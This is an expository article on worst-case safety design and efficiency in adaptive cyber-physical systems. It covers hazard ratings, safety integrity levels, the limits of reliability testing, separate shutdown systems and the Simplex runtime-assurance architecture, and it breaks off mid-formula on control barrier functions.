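# Worst-case safety design and efficiency in adaptive cyber-physical systems

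## How safety engineers use the worst case

Cyber-physical systems, such as robots, cars, aircraft and power grids, use software to sense and control physical equipment. *Cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, says that the computational and physical parts together determine what such a system does. A software fault can therefore injure someone, so engineers have to show in advance that this is very unlikely.

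Safety engineers usually use worst-case design. They work out the most demanding situation they think the machine could face, choose limits that are safe there, and apply those limits in every situation. As a result, on most days the machine runs slower or carries less than it safely could, or keeps more distance than it needs to.

A machine of this sort keeps the speed limits, distances and software components its designers gave it. An adaptive system changes its settings, components or behaviour while running, in response to its situation or its own condition. Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), an essay by the safety engineer Mario Trapp, describes a car driving into a cold, foggy valley. The drop in temperature disrupts the sensor that measures how fast the car is turning. The car replaces the sensor's reading with a lower-quality software estimate, and the functions that depend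 on the reading then also have to switch algorithms or parameters.

### From hazard to certificate

Trapp and Schneider (2014), in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, find that the principle of safety engineering is much the same across industries, though the vocabulary differs. They use the terms of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles. The process begins with hazards, which are potential sources of harm. A car that accelerates by itself is a hazard, but on an empty test track it hurts nobody. Harm usually occurs when a hazard coincides with a particular environment and mode of operation. Engineers call this combination a hazardous event, and they list and rate each one in a hazard analysis and risk assessment.

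The Federal Transit Administration, the US agency for public transport, sets out the three parts of the rating in its analysis of automated buses. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure measures how likely the vehicle is to be in the situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability measures whether the people involved could still avert the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A lookup table converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. This is equivalent to adding the class numbers, where a sum of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. If the sum is below seven or any class is zero, the event is rated QM, for quality management, and ordinary good production practice is enough.

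Engineers derive safety goals from the hazardous events. One goal for adaptive cruise control, given in Trapp's lecture *Resilience Revisited* (2025), is that the car must not accelerate unintentionally by more than 2 m/s² for more than one second. The goal has an integrity level, which determines how rigorously the engineers must build whatever enforces it.

IEC 61508, the general standard behind many industry-specific ones, has four safety integrity levels. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, compares them to the snow load that a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house stands. For a safety function needed less than once a year, level 1 means failing on fewer than one demand in ten. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows fewer than one failure in ten thousand demands. For functions in constant use, the limit falls from 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures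 per hour at level 1 to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. Higher levels also have stricter rules for hardware, software and working procedures, partly because the failure calculations do not cover every kind of fault.

Engineers then write the safety concept, which specifies which countermeasures will meet the goals and which parts of the system will implement them. They avoid some faults through strict development rules and remove others through testing. Because they assume that some faults will remain, they also add safety functions that limit harm during operation. A typical safety function in a factory is a laser scanner that stops a robot when somebody enters a preset field around it. In this case, standstill is the robot's safe state, the condition it can enter to avoid harm.

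Finally, a safety manager assembles the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the certifier accepts it, the certificate usually covers only one configuration. Trapp and Schneider report that in avionics, where verification and certification account for 60 to 70 percent of development costs, recertifying a system after even a small change can cost as much as the original certification, or more. Adaptive machines are hard to certify because they change their configuration by design.

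### Where the worst case enters

Safety engineers make worst-case assumptions at several points in this process. It helps to distinguish these assumptions because a machine might, for example, adapt to the weather but still treat every pedestrian as unpredictable.

The most familiar worst-case assumption is about the environment. For a bus that accelerates and brakes automatically, the Federal Transit Administration's list of operating situations includes slippery roads, snow, fog, sharp curves, steep grades, heavy loads and standing passengers. A fixed limit has to be safe in every combination of these conditions that engineers consider credible.

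The behaviour of people and other machines is harder to bound than the weather. Bus operators told the agency about intoxicated pedestrians wandering in the road after large events, and about passengers who dart into traffic to catch a bus. Machines pose a similar problem when they work in the same space without exchanging information. Adler and Feth, engineers at the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the sensor maker SICK, point out that a machine that cannot predict what its neighbour will do has to assume the most critical behaviour and move very cautiously, even when the neighbour is not about to behave that way.

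Components wear, so engineers must decide how much wear to assume. Ladkin's *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (2008) gives the example of a car whose brake lines must resist rupture and whose wheel nuts must stay tight between inspections. To meet this requirement, a designer must assume the brakes are as worn as they will be just before an inspection, so a new car is held to the same limits as a worn one.

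Engineers also design for the worst case in computing time, though this is less visible. A program's running time varies with its inputs and with what else the processor is doing, so engineers of time-critical systems look for the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the program can take on given hardware. They then reserve that much time in every cycle. In a moving vehicle, this time corresponds to distance. A car at 20 m/s travels two metres in each tenth of a second before its brakes respond.

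Finally, engineers use the worst case to set the integrity level. Trapp gives a cruise-control example with two situations. In a city, with the car stopping at a pedestrian crossing, he rates unintended acceleration E4, C3 and S2, which makes ASIL C. On a highway the injuries could be worse (S3), but the driver can cope more easily (C1), which makes ASIL B. The safety goal gets the higher of the two levels, so the engineers build to ASIL C, and the car carries ASIL C equipment even on highways, where the rating is only B.

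The required safety level can vary by more than one step between situations. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, analysed a delivery depot where sensors in the building guide driverless vans. One safety goal is that the sensors detect obstacles in a van's path. With vans below 10 mph and pedestrians kept out, the goal rates only QM. At 10 to 25 mph, it rates A with pedestrians kept out and C if people may walk anywhere. A depot that wants to permit all of these conditions has to install level C sensing throughout. Pandey and colleagues suggest starting with slow vans behind barriers and extending operation later. An operator can therefore avoid an expensive worst case without adaptation, by forbidding the situation that causes it.

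The method assumes the worst case for only some factors. Exposure measures how often a situation arises, so engineers may give less weight to one that rarely does. The Federal Transit Administration used national averages for exposure but noted that these can be wrong for a particular bus, since steep hills are rare for the average car but a daily event for a bus whose route includes one.

A worst-case distance or speed reduces capacity whenever conditions are better than assumed, while a worst-case integrity level costs money at the design stage but need not slow the machine. Most of the argument about efficiency concerns capacity.

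Worst-case assumptions also compound. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), from the British nuclear industry's Safety Case Forum, discusses this problem. If an analyst estimates a radiation dose by multiplying three uncertain quantities and sets each ten times too high to be safe, the estimate is a thousand times too high, and the analyst may not notice.

### Simplicity and conservatism

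Safety engineers also prefer simple designs, which people can more easily understand, check and trust. This preference is expressed in the KISS principle, "keep it simple, stupid", an American design maxim usually credited to the Lockheed aircraft engineer Kelly Johnson. In process plants, Lundteigen writes, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems, because anyone could follow a relay circuit, whereas a software fault might lie hidden for years until some rare condition triggered it. The industry eventually adopted software, with IEC 61508 (first published in 1998) as the governing standard.

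Simple design and worst-case design are different, though people often speak of them as one thing and the robot's preset protective field is an example of both. A rule is simple when someone can check it easily, and conservative to the extent that its limit is stricter than safety requires in the actual situation.

A rule can be simple without being conservative. Drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front, which is easy to check. But according to Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Stopping distances*, two seconds is a minimum for fast roads, and drivers should at least double it in the wet and increase it further on ice. A fixed two-second rule is therefore simple but unsafe on wet or icy roads.

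Conservative safety engineering is just as often complicated as simple. The Safety Case Forum recommends a worst-case shortcut when it has little downside. For example, an analyst with many sealed radioactive sources may treat them all as if they were the strongest and write one analysis instead of dozens. But the Forum also lists, among the symptoms of excessive conservatism, a safety case that has grown larger and more complex than expected, with more safety measures than similar plants need. The extra measures can even do harm, since maintenance workers receive real radiation doses while inspecting equipment that guards against an exaggerated accident. Fraunhofer IKS's *Adaptive safety and performance management* similarly argues that worst-case validation of machines leads to complicated and costly designs.

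Regulators also treat simplicity and conservatism as separate ideas. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), advises avoiding unnecessary complexity under one principle and applying appropriate conservatism under another. The distinction matters for the dispute over adaptive machines because one can give up worst-case limits and still want something simple underneath. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) firmly favours adaptation but leaves room for very simple, easily assured channels as a last layer of defence.

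### One car on three roads

The formula for a car's braking distance shows the trade-off between safety and efficiency. A car of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². Brakes that slow it at a constant rate a exert a force ma and remove energy m·a·d over a distance d. The car stops when this equals its initial kinetic energy, so the braking distance is d = v²/(2a).

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) can slow at 8 m/s² on a dry road, 4 on a wet one and 2 on snow. The wet figure agrees with the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions*, which says stopping distances at least double in the wet.

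| Road | Deceleration | Braking distance from 20 m/s | Top speed that allows a stop within 25 m | Impact speed if a car at 20 m/s has only 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 m/s² | 25 m | 20 m/s | none |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 50 m | 14.1 m/s | 14.1 m/s |
| Snow | 2 m/s² | 100 m | 10 m/s | 17.3 m/s |

If a fixed rule must be safe on snow, cars have to keep a 100 m gap every day of the year. On a dry road, 75 m of that gap is conservatism. If each car is 5 m long and travels at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 690 cars an hour with 100 m gaps and 2,400 with 25 m gaps, ignoring reaction time. The designer could instead fix the gap at 25 m and limit every car to 10 m/s, but this would still lose efficiency on dry roads because cars would travel more slowly than they safely could.

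An adaptive rule would keep a gap of 25 m on dry roads, 50 m on wet roads and 100 m on snow, and recover nearly all of the lost capacity. It works only if the car has a reliable measurement of the road surface. If the system misclassifies a dry road as snow, it wastes 75 m, but if it misclassifies snow as a dry road, the car reaches the obstacle at 17.3 m/s (62 km/h). A cautious designer will therefore have the car fall back on the 100 m gap whenever the measurement is in doubt, so the gain depends on how often the measurement can be trusted.

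The fixed rule also depends on judgement. Stopping distances on ice can reach ten times the dry figure, here 250 m, so a rule sized for snow covers the worst case only if the designer assumes that the car will never meet ice. A gap equal to the full braking distance also assumes that the vehicle ahead stops instantly. If that vehicle brakes at the same rate as the one behind, both cover the same distance, and the gap only needs to allow for the second driver's or system's reaction delay. Even the deceleration on a given road is open to argument. Trapp contrasts a braking distance of 24.1 m with one of 9.6 m and complains that designers use the deceleration that feels comfortable when they should use what is physically possible. The two distances fit a car at 50 km/h slowing at about 4 and 10 m/s².

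### Four positions

Engineers have responded to this trade-off in four main ways. Some would keep fixed limits and simple safety functions, accepting lower capacity so that people can check the machine. Others would let an adaptive controller run the machine, with a simple, trusted safety core that takes over before the controller can do harm. Schneider and colleagues want machines to assess risk while they run and set their limits from the current situation, "instead of relying on worst case assumptions". Others would replace the worst case with a risk budget, a small agreed probability of harm that the controller may allocate where it improves performance most.

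Safety engineers disagree about how much worst-case limits reduce efficiency, whether adaptation removes more danger than it adds, and what evidence a certifier can accept for a machine that will keep changing after certification.

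## The case for fixed limits and simple safety functions

Engineers who favour fixed limits know they are giving up capacity. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, write that "safety always trumps efficiency", and that if a safe system is too inefficient, its engineers have to find a different design. The three, software engineers at McMaster University in Ontario, draw mainly on nuclear power stations. The case for this view rests mostly on claims about what engineers can check.

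### Limits that do not depend on an estimate

A mistake about the context cannot make a fixed limit unsafe. A car that always keeps the 100 m gap can stop on snow even if its software has not detected the snow.

A car with a fixed limit still needs sensors to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, just as a robot needs a laser scanner to detect a person approaching. But these sensors measure the one quantity that the limit concerns, and engineers have long experience of building and duplicating them. An adaptive limit needs the same measurements plus an estimate of the road, the load or the people nearby, and this estimate has to be as reliable as the rest of the safety function. If the software mistakes snow for a dry road on one in every 500 occasions when the car needs its full gap, the function cannot be better than level 2 of IEC 61508, however good the brakes are, because level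 3 allows fewer than one failure in a thousand demands.

Wassyng and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story they heard but could not document. A hospital's radiotherapy machine had no separate safety system and exchanged data with the billing system. Somebody accidentally left its shields fully open, and a patient received an overdose. At the next visit, the machine retrieved the same settings from the billing records and repeated the overdose. Wassyng and colleagues propose a separate device into which the doctor enters the largest dose allowed for that patient. The device would monitor the radiation and enforce the limit whatever settings the main machine had retrieved. The limit varies from patient to patient, but the software cannot revise it.

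### Every mode multiplies the checking

Suppose a machine has ten components, each with three settings, such as normal, degraded and backup. It has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations. At ten minutes per test, a rig running day and night would take 410 days to test them all. An eleventh component would triple the number of configurations to 177,147.

The machine may also misbehave while it switches between configurations. There are about 3.5 billion possible switches if any configuration can follow any other, and about 1.2 million if only one component changes at a time, since each configuration can then switch to 20 others. A machine with one setting per component has only one configuration, so it never switches.

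Trapp and Schneider, who want adaptive machines to succeed, acknowledge that trying to cover every adaptation at design time can easily lead to a state-space explosion, in which there are too many cases to analyze. If the machine also connects to other machines during operation, its designers cannot even list the configurations in advance.

The count of 59,049 overstates the work if the components hardly affect one another. Ten fully independent components need only 30 checks, and there are only 405 ways to combine two settings from two different components. Engineers who checked only those pairs would have to show that no combination of three or more settings matters, which is hard to do for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that mechanical engineers can rely on continuity. A beam that holds ten tonnes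 will normally hold five, so one test covers a range of loads. But software fails on specific and often obscure combinations of events, so a configuration can fail even though all its neighbours passed. *How to Deal with the Complexity of Future Cyber-Physical Systems?* also traces unintended effects to the assumptions built into one piece of software about another, and to the resources they share.

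The lack of continuity also limits what worst-case margins can do. Engineers can build a beam to withstand more stress than it will ever bear, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no identifiable stress factor to add a margin to. A braking distance conservative enough for an icy road does not protect people from a programming error in the function that applies the brakes. Conventional designers therefore want simple software as well as conservative limits.

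### What testing can show

It might seem that engineers could skip the analysis and just run the machine for long enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how long that would take. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, that failures arrive at a constant average rate, and that the tester began with no opinion about what the rate is. The probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is then

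t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on the next thousand, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a million. Even odds on another billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Aviation authorities do ask for figures of this size, usually requiring airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

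Classical statistics leads to a similar result. A machine that fails at a constant rate λ survives a test of t hours with probability e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a machine with rate λ would survive it only 5 percent of the time, which gives t ≈ 3/λ. The table applies this formula to the IEC 61508 levels for functions in constant use.

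| Target | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free test on one unit | Failure-free test on 100 units at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 4 months |
| Level 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| Level 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| Level 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 years | 342 years |
| Airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion at about the same time and examined two possible ways round it. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the growing intervals between failures. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. To reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, testers would have to keep removing faults until the last one took, on average, between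 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The times are so long because frequent faults appear early and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independent failures would produce. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Independence is also very difficult to verify. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing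 will probably not reveal it.

A good track record is not enough evidence either. If a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that leaves a one in twelve chance that the next project falls short.

All of this applies to simple and adaptive programs alike, but there are two further reasons to favour simple ones. First, test results hold only for the version and environment tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so testers have to rebuild their confidence after each change, and a machine that reconfigures itself raises this problem repeatedly. Second, engineers can analyse a small program directly. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance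 for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. By 2012 Wassyng and colleagues could cite seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. Such a proof shows that the code matches its specification, but not that the specification is right for the real world.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their 1993 paper and found its basic message still valid, but denied having set any fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt with such tests is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong is itself correct.

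### Giving the safety system a smaller problem

If confidence has to come from analysis, engineers need a safety function small enough to analyse. Wassyng and colleagues argue that good programming alone will not produce one. They define problem complexity as the complexity of the simplest complete and accurate version of the task, and programming complexity as the complexity of the software that carries it out. They conjecture that programming complexity cannot fall below problem complexity, which they call conservation of complexity.

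Programmers usually divide a large task into modules. According to Wassyng and colleagues, this makes each part simpler but moves the difficulty into the interactions between parts. In one business application they examined, more than 80,000 functions in the middle layer could call three functions in the database.

Their own remedy is to move the safety requirements into a second system that has almost no contact with the first. The two together are as complex as the original, but the safety system has a much smaller problem to solve. Canadian regulations already require this separation in nuclear power stations. At the Darlington station in Ontario, the shutdown systems have about 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, while the control system has more than 500,000. Verification effort tends to grow exponentially with size, so the shutdown systems are far easier to verify than the difference in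 length suggests.

The programs differ in size because they do different jobs. The control system has to produce as much power as possible while keeping a constantly changing chain reaction stable and within limits. The shutdown system mostly compares readings of pressure, temperature, coolant flow and neutron activity with preset numbers. If a reading crosses its limit, the system shuts the reactor down. It normally cannot cancel a shutdown once it has begun, so the programmers need no logic for half-finished shutdowns or restarts. Wassyng and colleagues also list relaxing efficiency requirements as one way to reduce problem complexity. On this view, a fixed limit wastes some capacity but keeps the program simple enough for people to verify.

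Separation also reduces the reliability that has to be demonstrated by testing. A shutdown system acts only on demand, and Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 failure-free simulated demands would support that figure with 95 percent confidence, which is feasible. If the control system lets the plant reach a limit once every ten years, and the shutdown system then fails once in 10,000 times, an accident occurs once in 100,000 years. That is roughly once in a billion hours, the same as the airliner figure, and it requires only modest, testable reliability from each system.

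Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is valid only if they do not fail for the same reason. Butler and Finelli criticised this independence assumption, and separating the systems does not guarantee that it holds. Wassyng and colleagues want separate hardware so that a fault in one system cannot spread to the other, and different designs so that both do not contain the same mistake. The assumption is probably safer here than for three versions of one program, because a power-maximising controller and a list of limits have little in common.

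Wassyng and colleagues admit another weakness: nobody can measure problem complexity well, and lines of code are a crude substitute, so their conservation principle remains a conjecture. They also say that the physics calculations behind the shutdown limits are not at all simple. Some of the difficulty has moved from the running plant to the earlier analysis, which analysts at least have time to check before anyone depends on it.

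Manufacturers have pressed regulators to relax the separation between safety and control systems, mainly to save parts and development costs. Wassyng and colleagues reply that separation may well be cheaper in the long run, because a small, isolated safety system needs fewer corrections and engineers can change the control system with less re-verification.

### A design that an assessor can follow

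The designers of a safety function have trouble noticing what they have overlooked, so an independent assessor also reviews it. If the assessor reads 100 lines of code an hour, reviewing a shutdown program of 35,000 lines takes about nine working weeks. A control program of 500,000 lines takes around two and a half years, and few people could keep all of it in mind.

*Complexity Awareness as a First Class Citizen* (Elks, 2024) summarises computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's distinction between object complexity, which depends on the number and variety of a system's parts and connections, and cognitive complexity, which is how hard the system is for an observer to understand. *Simplicity* (Kopetz and Steiner, 2022) defines simplicity as the opposite of cognitive complexity. By this definition, whether a design is simple depends on who is trying to understand it. In certification that person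 is the assessor, who may find a design complex even if its own team finds it obvious.

Kopetz and Steiner endorse a recommendation by the US National Academies of "a serious and sustained commitment to simplicity" in both critical functions and the interactions between systems. They observe that many embedded systems are instead becoming more complex, as customers demand more functions along with more safety, security and energy saving. *Simplicity is Complex* (Kopetz, 2019) describes the same trend as a reversal, in which engineers had simplified many of the old design problems but complexity returned as systems grew. *Simplicity Considered Fundamental to Design for Predictability* (Halang, 2004) adds the economic argument that designers can get predictable behaviour at a reasonable cost if they make simplicity their basic principle.

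Fixed limits also make it easier to state what the assessor should check. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims from developers, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. An assessor can test an explicit claim such as "The robot stops within half a second whenever someone enters this marked area" with a tape measure and a timer. Before testing "The robot keeps a distance suited to the current risk", which is not yet explicit, the assessor would need to know how the robot estimates the risk, how often the estimate is wrong and what happens when it is.

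### Machines without a safe state

The main objection to the conventional approach is that it assumes a known environment and an available safe state. Engineers cannot identify the worst case without knowing the environment, and a simple safety function works only if some simple action will keep the system safe.

A factory press meets both conditions. It stays in one place, it can injure someone in only a few ways, and it stops when a hand crosses the light beam in front of it. A pressure vessel is similar. Its engineers know how strong it is and what it contains, and an automatic trip cuts off the heat or opens a vent when the pressure reaches the limit. Slowing the press or lowering the pressure reliably reduces the danger. A nuclear reactor mostly meets the conditions too, but its fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so someone has to keep cooling it to keep the reactor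 safe.

A vehicle in traffic does not meet the conditions, because its designers cannot list everything that other road users might do, and stopping can itself cause an accident. A car that brakes to a halt in a motorway lane may avoid the vehicle in front but be hit from behind. Gentler braking makes a rear collision less likely but a frontal one more likely, so no single setting is conservative against both. Car makers have traditionally relied on the driver to take over when an automatic function switches itself off, which is impossible in a driverless car. Even with a driver, the fallback becomes less safe as the automation improves. If the electronic stability control fails, the ordinary brakes still work, but a driver who has grown used to stability control may be going too fast for the brakes alone.

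An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so its control system has to keep working. Its reliability is therefore measured in failures per hour, and designers cannot establish it by testing 30,000 demands. They also cannot always avoid the problem by leaving out the computer. Littlewood and Strigini note that computerised flight controls provide some protection against pilot error, which a simpler aircraft would lack.

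Defenders of fixed limits can sometimes restrict the environment to meet their conditions, as a depot does when it keeps driverless vans slow and pedestrians behind barriers. This is not possible on a public road or in the air. The arguments about configurations and testing still apply there, and an adaptive flight controller is harder to verify than a fixed one. But the engineer cannot just switch off an unverified controller, because something has to keep flying the aircraft. Wassyng and colleagues concede that complete separation may be impossible for adaptive systems, but they still want the adaptive and safety components kept as separate as possible. The Simplex architecture is one such attempt, with a simple, trusted controller ready to take over from a more capable one.

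## The case for a simple safety core around an adaptive controller

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It is the best-known form of runtime assurance, which lets an unverified controller act only while a trusted component can still keep the machine safe. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

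### A slow sort and a fast sort

Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with a program that sorts a list. The order has to be correct, while speed is only desirable. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is simple and slow, but cannot verify a much faster program. They can still use the fast program if they run it with a timer and a small verified component. The component lets the program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks that the result is in order by comparing each item with the next. If the fast program runs out of time or returns a wrong answer, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

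For a million items, bubble sort needs about 500 billion comparisons, a good fast sort about 20 million and the check about one million. At a billion comparisons a second, these take eight minutes, 0.02 seconds and 0.001 seconds. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would be true even if a person did the sorting. The arrangement improves the usual speed, but anyone who needs the list by a fixed deadline must still allow eight minutes, because the fast program might fail.

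### From checking answers to checking states

It is often impossible to test quickly whether a steering command is correct, so Sha proposes checking where the command would take the machine. In a Simplex system, a high-performance controller, which may be adaptive or learned, normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified high-assurance controller stands by. A decision module accepts a command from the first controller only if the second could still recover from the resulting state.

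A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to bring the system back to stable operation. Any command that keeps the system inside this region is accepted, even a poor one.

The simple safety core was originally meant to make software upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a proven process improvement because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change it had stopped production. Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote would not have helped. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improvement, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug brings down the system. The researchers demonstrated their alternative on an inverted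 pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller balances it. They invited audiences to insert bugs into the controller while it ran, and report that the bugs could not make the control worse.

On an aircraft, the safety core has to be a second flight controller. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. According to Sha, while the normal controller is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within the states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

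The high-performance controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. One rescue is weak evidence of how often the system would fail, but it shows that a core with a single, simple manoeuvre can save an aircraft in service.

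### What engineers have to prove

Engineers no longer have to verify the high-performance controller to the same standard, and they can change it without repeating the safety proof. In return, they must prove the three properties that Sha lists for the rest of the system.

The first is protection, meaning that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the core. The 1995 design gave each subsystem its own memory space and routed the complex software's outside communications through the safety unit. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, do this for neural networks with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one, and the safety monitor and backup controller run in the other, which also handles the sensors and motors.

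The core must also run on time. Neural networks on graphics processors are fast on average, but their delays vary widely, so Nesti and colleagues have the core take over when a network's output arrives late. Their hypervisor reserves memory bandwidth for the core to keep the network from slowing the core down. They tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover.

Third, the core must work despite every fault that the engineers assume possible. In a moving machine, this includes recoverability, which means that the core must be able to return the machine to a safe state whenever it takes over. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

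Physical damage can undermine recoverability, because a damaged machine responds differently and may have a smaller region of attraction. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers aircraft that would use adaptive control only after damage. He thinks an automatic switch to the adaptive controller would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual switch. He proposes Simplex instead, in which an untrusted controller operates inside an envelope protected by a certified controller.

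Dividing the system in two does not by itself establish any of these properties. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case for a Simplex system must still analyse, including shared sensors, power supplies, processors and memory, and whether the decision module detects hazards early enough.

The high-performance controller must also be fairly reliable. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to supplement, not replace, confidence in that controller. As with a reactor's shutdown system, the accident rate depends on how often the safety core has to act. If the controller needed the core to intervene every day instead of once in ten years, the core would have to be about 3,650 times more reliable to keep accidents equally rare.

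### The switching rule

The rule for switching between controllers varies from system to system. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, set out a version for a delivery robot, which repeats the following steps every 50 milliseconds:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the robot will reach if it follows the command.
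3. The module checks whether that state lies in the region of attraction of a high-assurance controller.
4. If it does, the robot follows the command, and the module records which high-assurance controller could recover from the predicted state.
5. If it does not, the module discards the command and hands control to the high-assurance controller that it recorded in the previous cycle.
6. Once the robot is well inside the region again, the module returns control to the high-performance controller.

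The fifth step is safe because the module approved the previous command only after checking that a particular fallback controller could recover from the resulting state. The robot is now in that state, so that controller can take over. This holds only if the robot started inside the region, the prediction was accurate and the engineers calculated the region correctly.

In the sixth step, the module returns control only once the robot is some way inside the region. If it did so at the edge, the next command might take the robot out again, and the two controllers would alternate rapidly.

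### A robot that brakes better than its certificate

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a shelf at 4 m/s. Its engineers have certified its braking at 2 m/s², which allows for worn brakes, a full load and a dusty floor. At that rate, it needs d = v²/(2a) = 4 m to stop. On most days the brakes can achieve 4 m/s², which would stop it in 2 m. The decision module has to use the certified figure, so the core takes control 4 m from the shelf, twice as far away as is usually necessary. It may act slightly earlier, because the robot travels another 0.2 m between checks.

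If the core brakes at 2 m/s², the last 4 m take 2 seconds. If the robot instead held its speed for 2 m and then braked at 4 m/s², it would cover the same distance in 1.5 seconds. This loss is small, about eight minutes a day for a robot that makes 1,000 stops. The loss is greater in tight spaces. A robot that never has more than 2 m of clear floor ahead has to stay below 2.8 m/s, although it could safely travel at 4 m/s with the harder braking.

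The core therefore still relies on a worst-case assumption. Simplex gives engineers much more freedom in choosing a controller, but it does not relax the machine's limits. In the open, the adaptive controller can choose routes and speeds that nobody has verified. Near the shelf, the robot must respect the same braking figure as a conventional one, unless its designers also let the core update that figure from current conditions, as advocates of dynamic risk management propose.

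### Four ways to give the controller more room

For this robot, the braking formula gives the exact region from which the core can recover. Most machines are more complicated, and engineers can only prove that some smaller region is safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. These limits form a square of allowed states, and they prove that an ellipse inside it is safe. The ellipse covers about 69 percent of the square, but some states outside the ellipse are also safe. A decision module that used the ellipse would intervene in those states unnecessarily. Engineers have four main ways to reduce such interventions.

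**Safety filters.** A safety filter corrects a dangerous command by as little as possible and leaves the original controller in charge. Most filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which is zero or positive when state x is safe and negative otherwise. Consider a machine whose state changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) states the condition that a command must satisfy as

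L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

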